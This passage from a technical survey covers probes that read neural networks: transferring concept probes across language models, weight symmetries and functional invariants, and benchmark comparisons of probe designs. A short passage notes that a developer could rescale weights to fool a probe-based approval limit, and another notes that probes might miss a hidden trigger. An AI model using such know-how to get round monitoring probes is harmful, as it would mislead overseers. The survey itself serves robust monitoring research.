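| Concept | Qwen-7B (source) | Qwen-3B | Mistral-7B | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
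| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The sentiment probe lost almost no predictive power when transferred to Mistral, while the jailbreaking probe lost most of it. The random control shows that regression on an untrained network doesn't explain the results, although the harmful-content probe still scored 0.632 in that control. Simple word-frequency classifiers also do well on some of these safety benchmarks, so a high score alone doesn't show that two models share an abstract concept.

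The theorem about readouts gives these experiments only indirect support, because the activations came from three quarters of the way through each model. In a separate comparison of layers, probes on Qwen-7B's last layer transferred best to Mistral, with an average AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but they did nearly as well with Mistral's activations from a quarter of the way through as with those from its last layer. The theorem does not explain why these models' activations are linearly predictable from one another well before the readout.

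### What the quotient leaves out

Ridge regression is linear in the values it predicts, so transferring a bank probe through the quotient gives the same coefficients as training a linear probe on the target's activations to predict the source probe's scores. Predicting the source's full activations and then applying the probe also gives the same coefficients. In a test with a bank of eight probes, both methods scored 0.938 for toxicity and 0.972 for sentiment on Mistral.

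The difference appears with probes outside the bank. In a synthetic test, Lee and Kondor built two models around a shared set of eight hidden factors and trained five probes on the source model. New concepts that were combinations of the five transferred with at least 0.99 accuracy. A concept unrelated to the five had near-chance accuracy when transferred through the quotient, but about 0.99 when the regression predicted the full activations.

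The experiments on real data measured coverage by the in-span fraction, which is the share of a new probe's squared length that lies in directions the bank spans. For detecting privacy violations, this share was only 1.4%. The quotient method reached an AUROC of 0.677 on Mistral, compared with 0.929 for the full activations.

Lee and Kondor interpret this as an advantage of the quotient, because the in-span fraction gives a warning without any target labels. They define a silent failure as a concept with an in-span fraction below 5% whose full-activation transfer still reaches 0.75 on all three target models. Of 21 concepts, 24% were silent failures with the full bank and 38% with a bank of five. "Failure" is an odd term here, because these transfers succeeded despite low measured coverage. The figures therefore also show how many good monitors a strict coverage rule would reject.

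Coverage depends on the alignment texts as well as the bank. Aligning two models on film reviews transferred sentiment probes but not safety probes.

Sometimes the features a probe needs carry over to another model but the probe's coefficients do not. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one. The probes worked reasonably well on most datasets, but not on those about programming code or human languages. Retraining them on the same transferred features restored their performance.

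### Reading angles instead of coordinates

The probe by Bakker and Louizos uses the angles between an input's activations and those of the shared reference inputs, called anchors. It can therefore run on any other model that has processed the same anchors, without fitting a map. To avoid choosing a layer, they join the activations from all layers into one long list before measuring the angles.

Permutations and rotations preserve the angles between activation vectors, but rescaling individual neurons does not. In the two-unit network from earlier, the hidden activations are (0, 1) at x = 0 and (1, 4) at x = 1, and the angle between them is 14° whichever unit is listed first. The ReLU rescaling that doubles the first unit's output increases the angle to 27° without changing the network's function.

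Bakker and Louizos transferred probes between models using 300 or 600 anchors. Depending on the type of task, the transferred probes kept on average 85% to 99% of the above-chance AUROC of similar probes trained on the target model itself. These figures use a source probe chosen for how well it transferred between other models. For predicting early in a solution whether a model would solve a maths problem, the transferred probes reached an AUROC of 0.780, about the same as ordinary linear probes trained on the target with labels (0.779).

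The same maths probe failed on GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUROC of 0.524, although a probe trained on that model's own activations reached about 0.785. GPT-OSS-20B's activations therefore contained the information, but the source probe's rule for reading it did not apply to them. On the two-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, every transferred probe was near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, the target that answered least accurately.

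### Fewer symmetries inside the network

The affine argument relies on the readout being linear. Inside a multilayer perceptron, an activation function acts on each neuron separately, and few coordinate changes can pass through it. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, study the invertible matrices A for which there is another invertible matrix B with

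σ(Ah) = Bσ(h) for every h.

If this holds, we can multiply a layer's weights and biases by A and the next layer's weights by B⁻¹ without changing the function the network computes. These matrices form the intertwiner group of σ.

A 90° rotation is not in the group for ReLU. It takes h = (−1, −1) to (1, −1), which ReLU maps to (1, 0). But ReLU(h) = (0, 0), so Bσ(h) is (0, 0) for every B and cannot equal (1, 0). The table gives the group for several activation functions, including tanh and sine, which Kalogeropoulos and colleagues cover.

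| Activation function | Coordinate changes that can pass through it |
|---|---|
| None (identity) | Every invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Permutations combined with positive rescaling |
| Tanh, sine | Permutations combined with sign flips |
| Sigmoid | Permutations only |

Linear probes remain valid despite this objection, because a family closed under all affine maps is also closed under any smaller set of them. But the claim that polynomials are the only option is wrong. For a ReLU layer, weighted sums of √h₁, …, √h_d are not polynomials, yet they form a finite-dimensional space that is closed under permutations and positive rescaling. Probes that use only a few products of activations are also acceptable, because permuting and positively rescaling the neurons turns each product into a multiple of another single product.

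How much this matters depends on where the probe reads. The language-model probes above read the residual stream, a running total to which each transformer block adds its output. Rotations remain possible there because no elementwise activation function acts on the stream itself. General affine maps are ruled out because these models repeatedly divide the stream by its overall size, which rotations preserve but most invertible matrices change.

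Godfrey and colleagues also report evidence that trained networks differ in ways their built-in symmetries don't explain. They joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, trained from a different random start, and learned a map between the two halves. With an unrestricted affine map, the joined network nearly matched the accuracy of the originals. With a map limited to permutations and positive rescaling, it lost noticeably more accuracy, though less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer.

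Affine maps therefore seem to describe the relationship between separately trained networks better than permutations with rescaling do, even at ReLU layers, where affine maps are not exact symmetries. The comparison somewhat favors affine maps because they have far more parameters, which training may use to create a match. But low-rank affine maps did worse than permutations with rescaling despite having more parameters, so neuron-by-neuron matching does capture a real correspondence between the networks.

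### Full coordinate freedom

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues for a much stronger requirement in *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*. Nobody knows whether neurons, directions or something else are the right units for explaining a network, so he asks what a method could still find if its results had to stay the same after any smooth, reversible change of coordinates at any layer, including nonlinear changes.

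Few properties of a layer stay the same when its coordinates change. Near any given input, a layer behaves like a matrix, and changes of coordinates can turn this matrix into any other of the same size and rank, so they preserve only the rank. The rank shows whether the layer compresses its information into fewer numbers, such as 22 in a layer of 512. Across many inputs, changes of coordinates also preserve topological features, such as whether the inputs that give a certain output form a loop or a line.

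Wentworth concedes that this is too little. Sparsity, where each quantity depends on only a few others, should matter in any good theory of interpretability. But with full freedom to change coordinates, we can always choose ones in which a layer is sparse, so we learn nothing from finding sparsity. Simple probes have a similar problem. By the polynomial theorem, a finite-dimensional probe space closed under all these changes must consist of polynomials up to some degree. But replacing h₁ by h₁ + h₁³ triples the degree of any power of h₁, so the only probes left are constants.

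Some readers replied that the architecture already narrows the choice of coordinates, since ReLU favours the individual neurons. Wentworth answered that this holds for linear changes of coordinates but not once nonlinear ones are allowed. He preferred to rule out coordinate systems that change drastically when the parameters change slightly.

Another reader proposed allowing only changes that produce a neural network of the same kind. For ReLU networks, the only such changes are permutations and rescaling, except in degenerate networks, which a smaller network could replace. Degenerate networks are a vanishingly small share of all parameter settings, but the reader suspects that training pushes real networks towards them. The reader points out that many trained networks keep working after researchers remove a large part of their weights.

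## Does ignoring neuron order capture what a network computes?

A probe of a network's behaviour must ignore neuron order, but that is not enough. Its output can still change under other weight changes that preserve the network's function, such as rescaling a ReLU neuron.

A two-unit ReLU network with units (w, b, a) = (1, 0, 2) and (3, 1, −1) computes the same function if we double w and b in the second unit and halve a, which gives (6, 2, −0.5). The sum of wₖaₖ, which is the function's slope for large positive x, stays at −1. The sum of squared incoming weights, wₖ², also ignores neuron order, but it rises from 10 to 37. Rescaling both units could give it any positive value without changing the network's outputs.

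The second sum can also be the same for networks that compute different functions. Changing the second unit's a from −1 to −2 changes f(1) from −2 to −6 but leaves the sum of squares at 10.

Orbit averaging removes only the dependence on neuron order, so the averaged reading may or may not change when the network is rescaled. The average of w₁a₁ is −0.5 for both the original and the rescaled network, while the average of w₁² is 5 for one and 18.5 for the other.

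### Other changes that preserve the function

Rescaling is specific to ReLU and similar activation functions, but most common components allow some change to the weights that doesn't affect what the network computes. The table lists several of these changes, mostly from the survey by Zhao and colleagues.

| Component | Change that preserves the function |
|---|---|
| Tanh neuron | Flip the signs of its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights |
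| Sigmoid neuron | Make the same flip and add the old outgoing weights to the next layer's biases |
| Neuron followed by batch normalization, which standardizes its values over a batch of inputs | Multiply its incoming weights by any positive number |
| Final layer whose scores a softmax turns into probabilities | Add the same list of numbers to every row of the weight matrix |
| Attention head | Multiply the query matrix by an invertible matrix and compensate in the key matrix |
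| LoRA update UV, a product of two thin matrices that fine-tuning adds to a weight matrix | Replace U with UM⁻¹ and V with MV, for any invertible M |

The sigmoid entry follows from the identity sigmoid(z) = 1 − sigmoid(−z). Because of the constant 1, this flip requires changing the next layer's biases and is not one of the linear coordinate changes that can pass through a sigmoid. For LoRA, a probe can avoid the ambiguity by reading the product UV instead of U and V separately.

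Redundant neurons also allow weights to change without changing what the network computes. If two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. For example, if each neuron is written as (incoming weight, bias, outgoing weight), then (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, 0) together compute 2 ReLU(x), and so do (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −3). A ReLU neuron that never switches on can have any outgoing weights, and a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero can have any incoming weights.

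Some changes fit none of these descriptions. The three-neuron bump from the discussion of test inputs has a mirror-image form:

ReLU(c − ε − x) − 2 ReLU(c − x) + ReLU(c + ε − x).

Flipping the sign of every w and b in the bump network leaves its function unchanged, but it turns every w from 1 to −1, which no reordering or positive rescaling can do. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, flipping the signs of a neuron's w and b subtracts a(wx + b) from the output, where a is the neuron's outgoing weight. For the bump, these three terms add up to zero only because the outgoing weights are exactly 1, −2 and 1, so a slight change to one of them would break the equivalence.

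### When the function determines the weights

Identifiability theorems give conditions under which a network's function determines its parameters, up to a known set of changes to those parameters. Where such a theorem holds, a probe whose output is unaffected by all of these changes is a functional invariant, meaning it gives the same output for any two networks that compute the same function.

The classical result is for tanh. Zhao and colleagues credit Sussmann (1992) and Fefferman and Markel (1993) with proving that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same architecture and the same parameters up to neuron permutations and sign flips. With one hidden layer, the condition is that the network is minimal, meaning that no narrower network computes the same function. This rules out three things:

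- a neuron with no effect on the output, because its outgoing weights are all zero;
- a neuron with a constant output, because its incoming weights are all zero;
- two neurons whose incoming weights and biases are equal or exactly opposite, since one neuron could do the work of both.

Deep tanh networks need only a few conditions that almost all parameter settings meet, according to *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021).

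For a minimal tanh network with one hidden layer of m neurons, exactly m! × 2ᵐ parameter settings compute the same function. Settings that differ only in neuron order form one orbit, so there are 2ᵐ orbits, one for each pattern of sign flips. With 32 neurons, that is about 4.3 billion orbits, and a probe that ignores only neuron order could give a different reading on each. The set-based design applies a function φ to each neuron and sums the results. Replacing φ(w, b, a) with φ(w, b, a) + φ(−w, −b, −a) makes the probe ignore sign flips as well, so its reading on these networks depends only on the function they compute.

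Ignoring neuron order is enough to capture what some networks compute. In Gaussian radial basis function networks, each hidden unit responds to the distance between the input and a stored centre. Zhao and colleagues report a 1994 proof that reordering the hidden units is the only way to change these networks' parameters without changing the function they compute.

ReLU networks are harder. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) covers every architecture whose input and hidden layers each have a width of at least two. It proves that each one has an open set of parameter settings that the network's function determines up to permutation and positive rescaling. An open set contains every setting close enough to any of its members, so these settings are not isolated cases. But the "most" in the title refers to architectures, and the theorem does not establish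 what share of an architecture's settings are identifiable. The width condition also excludes the two-unit example, which has a single input.

The maximum number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can change the function is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron has one direction of rescaling that leaves the function unchanged. For a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons each and one output, the maximum is 1,185 − 64 = 1,121.

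For tanh networks with one hidden layer, removing redundant neurons removes the extra ambiguity. Grillo and Montúfar show that this fails for deep ReLU networks. Some architectures have an open set of minimal settings in which the parameters can still vary continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function. A network with one neuron in each of two hidden layers gives a sense of how this can happen:

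f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x + t) − 1 − t).

For every t above −1, this equals ReLU(x − 1). The first neuron switches on at x = −t, but the second neuron is off there, so the switch does not affect the output. Deleting either neuron would leave a constant function, yet t can vary within this range without changing the output.

It is unclear how often trained networks have hidden symmetries of this kind. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments by Grigsby and colleagues in which networks with wider inputs and layers were less likely to have them, and deeper networks were more likely to.

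### Spare neurons

The tanh theorem requires a network with no redundant neurons, and training may not produce one. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, describe condensation, a widely observed tendency of neurons in the same layer to align during training. A network with fully aligned neurons is equivalent to a narrower one.

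Once two neurons have identical incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, they receive identical gradients, so they stay identical whatever the training data or loss function. The paper proves that for typical networks with one hidden layer, every region of parameter space that training cannot leave, regardless of data and loss, comes from a symmetry. The proof assumes an analytic activation function and training in infinitely small steps. Random noise in the updates could separate neurons that are only approximately equal.

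Even one spare neuron changes the functional class greatly. In a minimal tanh network the equivalent settings are isolated points. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof by Şimşek and colleagues that adding one neuron to each layer joins them into a single connected set. The spare neuron works like the empty square in a sliding puzzle:

1. Give the spare neuron zero outgoing weights, so its incoming weights can change freely, and move them to match those of neuron A.
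2. Shift A's outgoing weights gradually to the spare neuron. The total stays the same, so the function does too.
3. A's old position is now spare, and neuron B can move into it in the same way.

Repeating these steps can put the neurons in any order without changing the function at any point. A probe that ignores neuron order gives the same reading at both ends of this path, but its readings may differ in between.

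### Networks that agree only on the data

Two networks can also give the same output on every input they will ever receive but differ on other inputs. If all inputs to the two-unit network are non-negative, the output of each unit is linear in x, and f(x) = −x − 1. A network with units (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1) gives the same outputs for x ≥ 0, but at x = −1 the original network outputs 0 and the new one outputs −1.

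Zhao and colleagues define a data-dependent symmetry as a change that preserves a network's outputs on particular data. They also define a looser kind that preserves only the average loss over a distribution of inputs.

In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) study how such symmetries arise in training. They start with a method that makes neurons non-interchangeable by fixing a random selection of weights in each layer at constant values. Neurons with different fixed weights can no longer swap places exactly. But real data tends to vary in far fewer directions than it has coordinates. A neuron that receives no input from one pixel, for example, can often recover that pixel's value from correlated pixels. So every neuron may still be able to compute the same functions on the data, though some may need larger weights.

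Bürgin and colleagues tested whether neurons took the same roles in separate training runs. They used the straight-line test described earlier, but without aligning the neurons first. When the fixed weights were all zero, performance fell sharply along the line, much as it does in ordinary networks. Reordering the neurons reduced the drop about as much as it does in those networks, even though reordering is not an exact symmetry of this design. When the fixed weights were large, performance held up for multilayer perceptrons and, to some extent, for deeper image classifiers.

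The number of dimensions in the data also mattered. In a synthetic experiment with 64 hidden neurons and large fixed weights, training accuracy halfway between two networks was 46.4 percentage points lower than at the ends when the data varied in 2 dimensions, 15.7 points lower with 8 dimensions, and 6.1 points lower with 32. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks, but the trend matches the theory, which predicts that neurons can swap roles more easily when the data has fewer dimensions.

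These experiments concern trained networks, not probes, but they affect what a probe for behaviour should ignore. A probe that only predicts a network's accuracy on data like its training data should ignore differences on other inputs, but a probe that checks for a hidden trigger, like the small mark in the earlier example, could miss it by doing so. A functional invariant therefore needs a stated set of inputs. Dayan and colleagues provide one by defining the function as a map on a chosen compact set of inputs.

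### What each route guarantees

The table compares what different probes guarantee for any trained coefficients. "May change" means that the design allows the reading to change, although training may make the change small.

| Probe | Neurons reordered | ReLU neuron rescaled | Any other change that preserves the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full average over orderings | Constant | May change | May change |
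| Permutation-equivariant architecture | Constant | May change | May change |
| ScaleGMN, which also handles scaling | Constant | Constant | May change |
| Outputs on fixed test inputs | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| HiddenProbe, which also records hidden layers | Constant | May change | May change |

Probes that read only a network's outputs on a set of test inputs give the strongest guarantee that networks computing the same function get equal readings. The readings can still be inaccurate, because networks that differ only on inputs outside the test set also get equal readings.

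HiddenProbe provides only part of this guarantee. At x = 0 and x = 1, the second unit of the example network outputs 1 and 4 before rescaling, and 2 and 8 afterwards. Sarangi and colleagues study only measurements that depend on the function alone, but their probe receives more information than the function determines and has to learn to ignore some of it. This is less of a problem for attention layers, whose responses do not depend on the invertible matrices.

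For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the earlier substitution of w|a|, b|a| and the sign of a removes the effect of rescaling before the weights reach the probe. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) develops a representation for deeper networks that rescaling does not affect. Neither method gives the two forms of the bump the same representation, so hidden symmetries remain a problem for any probe that takes weights as input.

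### Whether a functional invariant is the right goal

A functional invariant cannot distinguish two networks that reach the same outputs by different internal steps. For example, the two networks described earlier both compute 8 ReLU(x), but one connects its hidden neurons in a single ring and the other in two separate rings. Whether a probe should distinguish them depends on what the probe is used for.

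The best argument for requiring a functional invariant is that a verdict about a model's behaviour should not depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights the model uses. Suppose a regulator approves models only if a probe's reading is below some limit. If rescaling the weights changes the reading, a developer could bring a failing model under the limit without changing what the model does. This is a practical example of the requirement that Yao and colleagues state.

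But some properties of the parameterization matter in practice, as Dayan and colleagues point out. Training often penalizes the overall size of the weights, which helps networks do well on new data. Researchers use the curvature of the loss to estimate a network's uncertainty and to trace its predictions back to particular training examples. Pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller, often relies on the size of each weight. If we delete every weight smaller than 0.6 in magnitude from the two-unit network, its output at x = 1 stays at −2. In the rescaled version, the same rule deletes the outgoing weight of −0.5, and the output becomes 2.

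The effect of further training also depends on a network's parameters, not just on the function it computes. The unit (1, 0, 2) and its rescaled version (4, 0, 0.5) both compute 2 ReLU(x). Suppose we train each on the input x = 1 with a target output of 1, using the loss ½(output − target)², a step size of 0.1 and a bias fixed at 0. After one step of gradient descent, the first unit outputs 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52 and the second outputs 3.95 × 0.1 = 0.395. They differ because the loss has different curvature at the two units. For a target of 2, which both units match exactly, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to w and a is w² + a². This is 5 for the first unit and 16.25 for the second, so the same step size has a larger effect on the second. A functional invariant has the same value for both units, so it can't predict that they will respond differently to fine-tuning.

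A common argument for studying internal steps is that a network that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons may fail on new inputs. This justifies looking beyond test outputs, but it doesn't count against functional invariants, because two networks in the same functional class agree on every input and so fail on the same ones. The argument applies only to networks that agree on the tested inputs but differ on others. A probe that reads the weights could tell those networks apart and still be a functional invariant.

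A network's internal steps matter in their own right when someone plans to change the network or explain how it works. A reading for these purposes should usually still ignore neuron order and rescaling, which change how the parameters are written down but not the sequence of steps. One example is the rank of the middle weight matrix, which differs between the two ring networks but stays the same under reordering and rescaling. It therefore falls between the orbit and the functional class in strictness.

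The right requirement depends on the measurement:

| Measurement | Changes that the reading should ignore |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, or whether a network ever gives a forbidden answer | Every change that preserves the function on the chosen inputs |
| How the network reaches its answers | Reordering, rescaling and the other known symmetries |
| Effect of pruning or further training, curvature, size of the weights | Reordering, but not rescaling |

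### Testing a probe

Since we can apply the known symmetries exactly, it is easy to test whether a probe meant to measure behaviour ignores them:

1. Make several altered copies of each target network. Reorder its neurons, multiply the incoming weights and bias of each ReLU neuron by a random factor between ½ and 2 and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor, flip the signs of tanh neurons, and insert random invertible matrices into attention heads.
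2. Run the original and the copies on many inputs to confirm that their outputs match up to rounding error. Attention matrices that are close to non-invertible can make this error large.
3. Apply the probe to every copy and divide the variance of its readings among copies of one network by the total variance over all networks and copies. A ratio of 0 means that the reading ignores these changes, while a ratio near 1 means that it mostly reflects how the parameters are written down.
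4. Make other copies whose function has changed in a way that affects the property of interest, and check that the reading moves. Otherwise a probe that always returns 7 would pass.

It is best to report the ratio separately for each type of change, because the remedies differ. If we multiply the incoming weights of the second unit in the example network by ½, 1 and 2, and divide its outgoing weight by the same factor, the sum of squared incoming weights is 3.25, 10 and 37, while the sum of wₖaₖ is −1 each time. The sum of squares would still pass a test that used only reordering.

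A probe with a poor result may still do well on ordinary networks. Many are trained with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared parameters. Among all rescalings of a ReLU neuron, this penalty is smallest when the squares of the incoming weights and bias add up to the same total as the squares of the outgoing weights. Training therefore favours one rescaling, and the others may be rare in practice. The result matters more when networks come from many sources with different training methods, or when someone has a reason to manipulate the probe's output.

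Even a good result is limited, because the test covers only the symmetries we know how to apply. To look for others, we could train new networks of the same architecture, from different random starting points, to reproduce the original's outputs. Their functions would match the original's only approximately, so a small change in the probe's reading would be acceptable. A large change would mean either that the probe depends on more than behaviour or that the networks differ on inputs outside the training set. Running both networks on a wider range of inputs could help distinguish these explanations.

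## Which route works better in practice?

Most comparisons of probes for whole networks use two tasks. In one, each target network stores a single picture, and the probe has to name what the picture shows. In the other, each target network is an image classifier, and the probe has to predict its accuracy on test images.

Both answers depend only on the function that the target network computes, which favours probes that read outputs. For a stored picture, we could even run the network at every pixel location and give the resulting image to an ordinary image classifier. Such classifiers exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs, so this task doesn't require a probe and is useful mainly for testing how well probes read weights.

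Kendall's τ is the usual score for accuracy prediction. It compares the order of the predictions with the true order. To compute it, we count the pairs of classifiers that the probe orders correctly, subtract the pairs it orders wrongly, and divide by the total number of pairs. Suppose four classifiers have accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and a probe predicts 58%, 55%, 71% and 90%. It orders five of the six pairs correctly, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. A perfect order gives 1 and random guessing gives about 0. If there are no ties, the share of correct pairs is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.9 means that 95% of pairs are in the right order. Adding 20 points to every prediction would not change τ, because it depends only on order.

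### Naming a stored picture

In September 2026, Sarangi and colleagues compared HiddenProbe, which records the hidden layers, with ProbeGen, which records only the outputs, and with several probes that read weights. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each probe classified correctly, with standard errors over five training runs. A dash means there is no score.

| Probe | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, augmented |
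|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Weight Space networks | 85.7 ± 0.6 | 67.1 ± 0.3 | 34.5 ± 0.4 | 41.3 ± 0.1 |
| Neural Functional Networks (NFN) | 79.1 ± 0.8 | 68.9 ± 0.6 | 33.4 ± 0.1 | 46.6 ± 0.1 |
| Neural Functional Transformers | – | – | – | 63.4 ± 0.0 |
| ScaleGMN | 96.6 ± 0.2 | 80.8 ± 0.1 | 38.8 ± 0.1 | 57.0 ± 0.5 |
| ProbeGen | 98.4 ± 0.1 | 87.7 ± 0.3 | 57.0 ± 0.6 | 56.3 ± 0.3 |
| HiddenProbe | 98.6 ± 0.1 | 88.6 ± 0.5 | 58.0 ± 0.2 | 60.6 ± 0.2 |

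On the first three sets, both probes that use test inputs beat every probe that reads weights, by 18 points or more on CIFAR-10. Even the random pixel locations from the earlier ProbeGen experiments gave 85.6% on clothing pictures, compared with 80.8% for ScaleGMN. HiddenProbe's lead over ProbeGen is much less certain, at only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference on each of these sets.

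The ranking changes on the augmented set, which includes extra networks for the same pictures. With the extra networks, ScaleGMN gains 18 points and NFN gains 13, while ProbeGen gains nothing. This is probably because two networks trained separately on one picture have very different weights but nearly the same outputs, so the second adds little information for a probe that uses only outputs. Neural Functional Transformers, which use weights, lead HiddenProbe by almost 3 points on the augmented set.

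Sarangi and colleagues copied the baseline scores from earlier papers, so different teams tuned the probes, perhaps on different training sets. In its original experiments, NFN scored 92.9% on MNIST and 75.6% on Fashion-MNIST, far above its scores in the table. The number of training networks per picture could explain such a gap. When Navon and colleagues raised it from one to ten, their own probe's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose from 67.1% to 75.1%. Differences of a few points between probes from different papers are therefore weak evidence that one probe is better, although ProbeGen's 18-point lead on CIFAR-10 is harder to attribute to differences in setup.

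The comparison between HiddenProbe and ProbeGen is fairer. The two have the same number of parameters. Where ProbeGen had no published score, Sarangi and colleagues trained it and tried the same 27 combinations of training settings for both.

### Predicting accuracy

The next table gives Kendall's τ for predicting the accuracy of small convolutional classifiers. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. In the mixed CIFAR-10 set, the classifiers differ in depth, width and activation function.

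| Probe | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10, greyscale | CIFAR-10, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multilayer perceptron on the weights | 0.878 ± 0.001 | 0.809 ± 0.003 | 0.880 ± 0.000 | – |
| Simple statistics of each layer's weights | 0.926 ± 0.000 | 0.843 ± 0.000 | 0.914 ± 0.000 | 0.719 ± 0.010 |
| NFN | 0.942 ± 0.001 | 0.931 ± 0.005 | 0.934 ± 0.001 | – |
| ScaleGMN | – | – | 0.941 ± 0.006 | – |
| Neural Graphs, weights only | – | 0.872 ± 0.001 | 0.935 ± 0.000 | 0.817 ± 0.007 |
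| Neural Graphs, weights and 128 test inputs | – | – | 0.938 ± 0.000 | 0.885 ± 0.005 |
| Outputs on 128 test inputs, no generator | – | – | 0.936 ± 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.008 |
| ProbeGen | 0.954 ± 0.001 | 0.873 ± 0.008 | 0.957 ± 0.001 | 0.932 ± 0.006 |
| HiddenProbe | 0.966 ± 0.004 | 0.957 ± 0.005 | 0.965 ± 0.000 | 0.940 ± 0.006 |

Neuron order matters less for predicting a network's accuracy than for classifying stored pictures. A plain perceptron that takes the weights in whatever order they come ranks about 94% of the greyscale CIFAR-10 pairs correctly, and simple statistics, which ignore order, rank nearly 96% correctly. Accuracy is probably related to the overall size and spread of the weights, which a probe can pick up without knowing which neuron does what. For stored digits, the same kind of statistics classified only 39.8% correctly.

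ProbeGen outperforms probes that read weights except on SVHN, where NFN scores 0.931 and ProbeGen 0.873. HiddenProbe beats both with 0.957. NFN's result is unusual, because most other weight-reading designs score between 0.84 and 0.88. Its spread is also hard to compare with the others, because Sarangi and colleagues label all spreads as standard errors over five runs, but NFN's was the range over two runs in the original experiments.

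On the mixed set, ProbeGen and HiddenProbe score clearly higher than the probes that read weights, and the gap between those two is within the error bars. The Neural Graphs results suggest why. Giving this graph-based probe 128 test inputs raised its score from 0.817 to 0.885, but a probe that used 128 test inputs and no weights scored 0.889, so the weights added nothing measurable. A weight-reading probe has to learn what weights mean in each architecture, whereas a classifier's outputs have the same format in all of them.

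HiddenProbe's advantage over ProbeGen may come partly from hand-chosen features, not just from its use of hidden layers. For convolutional classifiers, HiddenProbe also computes means, maxima and standard deviations of the hidden responses. A synthetic experiment by Sarangi and colleagues does support the value of the hidden layers. They tried to reconstruct a two-layer attention network from its responses. Nine test sequences were enough for an essentially exact copy when they recorded the hidden layer, compared with about 31 when they used only the final outputs.

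The remaining sets contain small transformers trained on MNIST digits or on AGNews, which consists of news articles sorted by topic. Sarangi and colleagues also scored the probes on just the transformers with at least 80% accuracy, which is closer to the choice someone faces when picking a good model. The strongest weight-reading probe is the version of Transformer-NFN from *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks*.

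| Probe | MNIST, all | MNIST, 80% and up | AGNews, all | AGNews, 80% and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multilayer perceptron | 0.866 ± 0.002 | 0.873 ± 0.007 | 0.879 ± 0.006 | 0.862 ± 0.006 |
| Transformer-NFN, quasi-equivariant | 0.911 ± 0.001 | 0.892 ± 0.001 | 0.914 ± 0.001 | 0.896 ± 0.001 |
| ProbeGen | 0.898 ± 0.001 | 0.851 ± 0.003 | 0.885 ± 0.001 | 0.855 ± 0.002 |
| HiddenProbe | 0.920 ± 0.003 | 0.898 ± 0.002 | 0.916 ± 0.002 | 0.901 ± 0.002 |

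HiddenProbe's lead on the full AGNews set is within the error bars. ProbeGen scores lower than the weight-reading probe in every column, and among the more accurate transformers it also scores lower than the plain perceptron. ProbeGen's score on the full AGNews set is uncertain, since another table in the same paper gives 0.882 ± 0.005. Final outputs seem to separate good transformers from bad ones quite well, but to be less useful for ranking the good ones.

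### Permuted copies and aligned neurons

None of these tables includes results for orbit averaging. The closest evidence comes from experiments that use permuted copies or alignment to help an ordinary perceptron handle neuron order. Navon and colleagues trained four probes with the same data, loss and training procedure. Three were perceptrons. The first took the raw weights as input, the second was also trained on randomly permuted copies, and the third took weights that an alignment algorithm had put in a common order. The fourth probe was a Deep Weight Space network.

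The experiments used three kinds of task. The first used networks that store pictures. In the second, each network stored a wave a·sin(bx), and the probe learned a short summary of the network from which a linear model had to recover a and b. In the third, the probe adjusted the weights of image classifiers to suit corrupted photographs. Without adjustment, the classifiers' accuracy was 60.9%.

| Probe | MNIST (%) | Fashion-MNIST (%) | Sine waves, squared error | Adapted classifiers (%) |
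|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, raw weights | 17.6 | 19.9 | 7.39 | 64.3 |
| Perceptron, permuted copies | 29.3 | 22.8 | 5.65 | 64.7 |
| Perceptron, aligned weights | 59.0 | 47.8 | 4.47 | 67.7 |
| Deep Weight Space network | 85.7 | 67.1 | 1.39 | 71.4 |

Alignment, a form of canonical ordering, more than tripled the accuracy on digits, so much of the difficulty of reading raw weights comes from neuron order. Permuted copies helped far less, and barely at all on Fashion-MNIST and the classifiers. The equivariant architecture performed best in every comparison, by a clear margin.

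NFN's original experiments show the same pattern. Training on permuted copies raised a perceptron's accuracy from 14.5% to 21.0% on networks that store digits and from 25.4% to 33.8% on networks that store 3D shapes. NFN reached 92.9% and 88.7%. Memorization of the training networks doesn't fully explain the perceptrons' low accuracy, because they had trouble fitting even their training data, and permuted copies made this worse. An ordinary perceptron of the size tested apparently can't learn to give the same answer for so many neuron orderings.

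Averaging over sampled orderings at test time might not make them competitive. In the earlier experiment on points in the plane, averaging over 25 random orderings instead of using one improved accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Navon and colleagues did not test such an average as a baseline, and they did not match the probes for compute.

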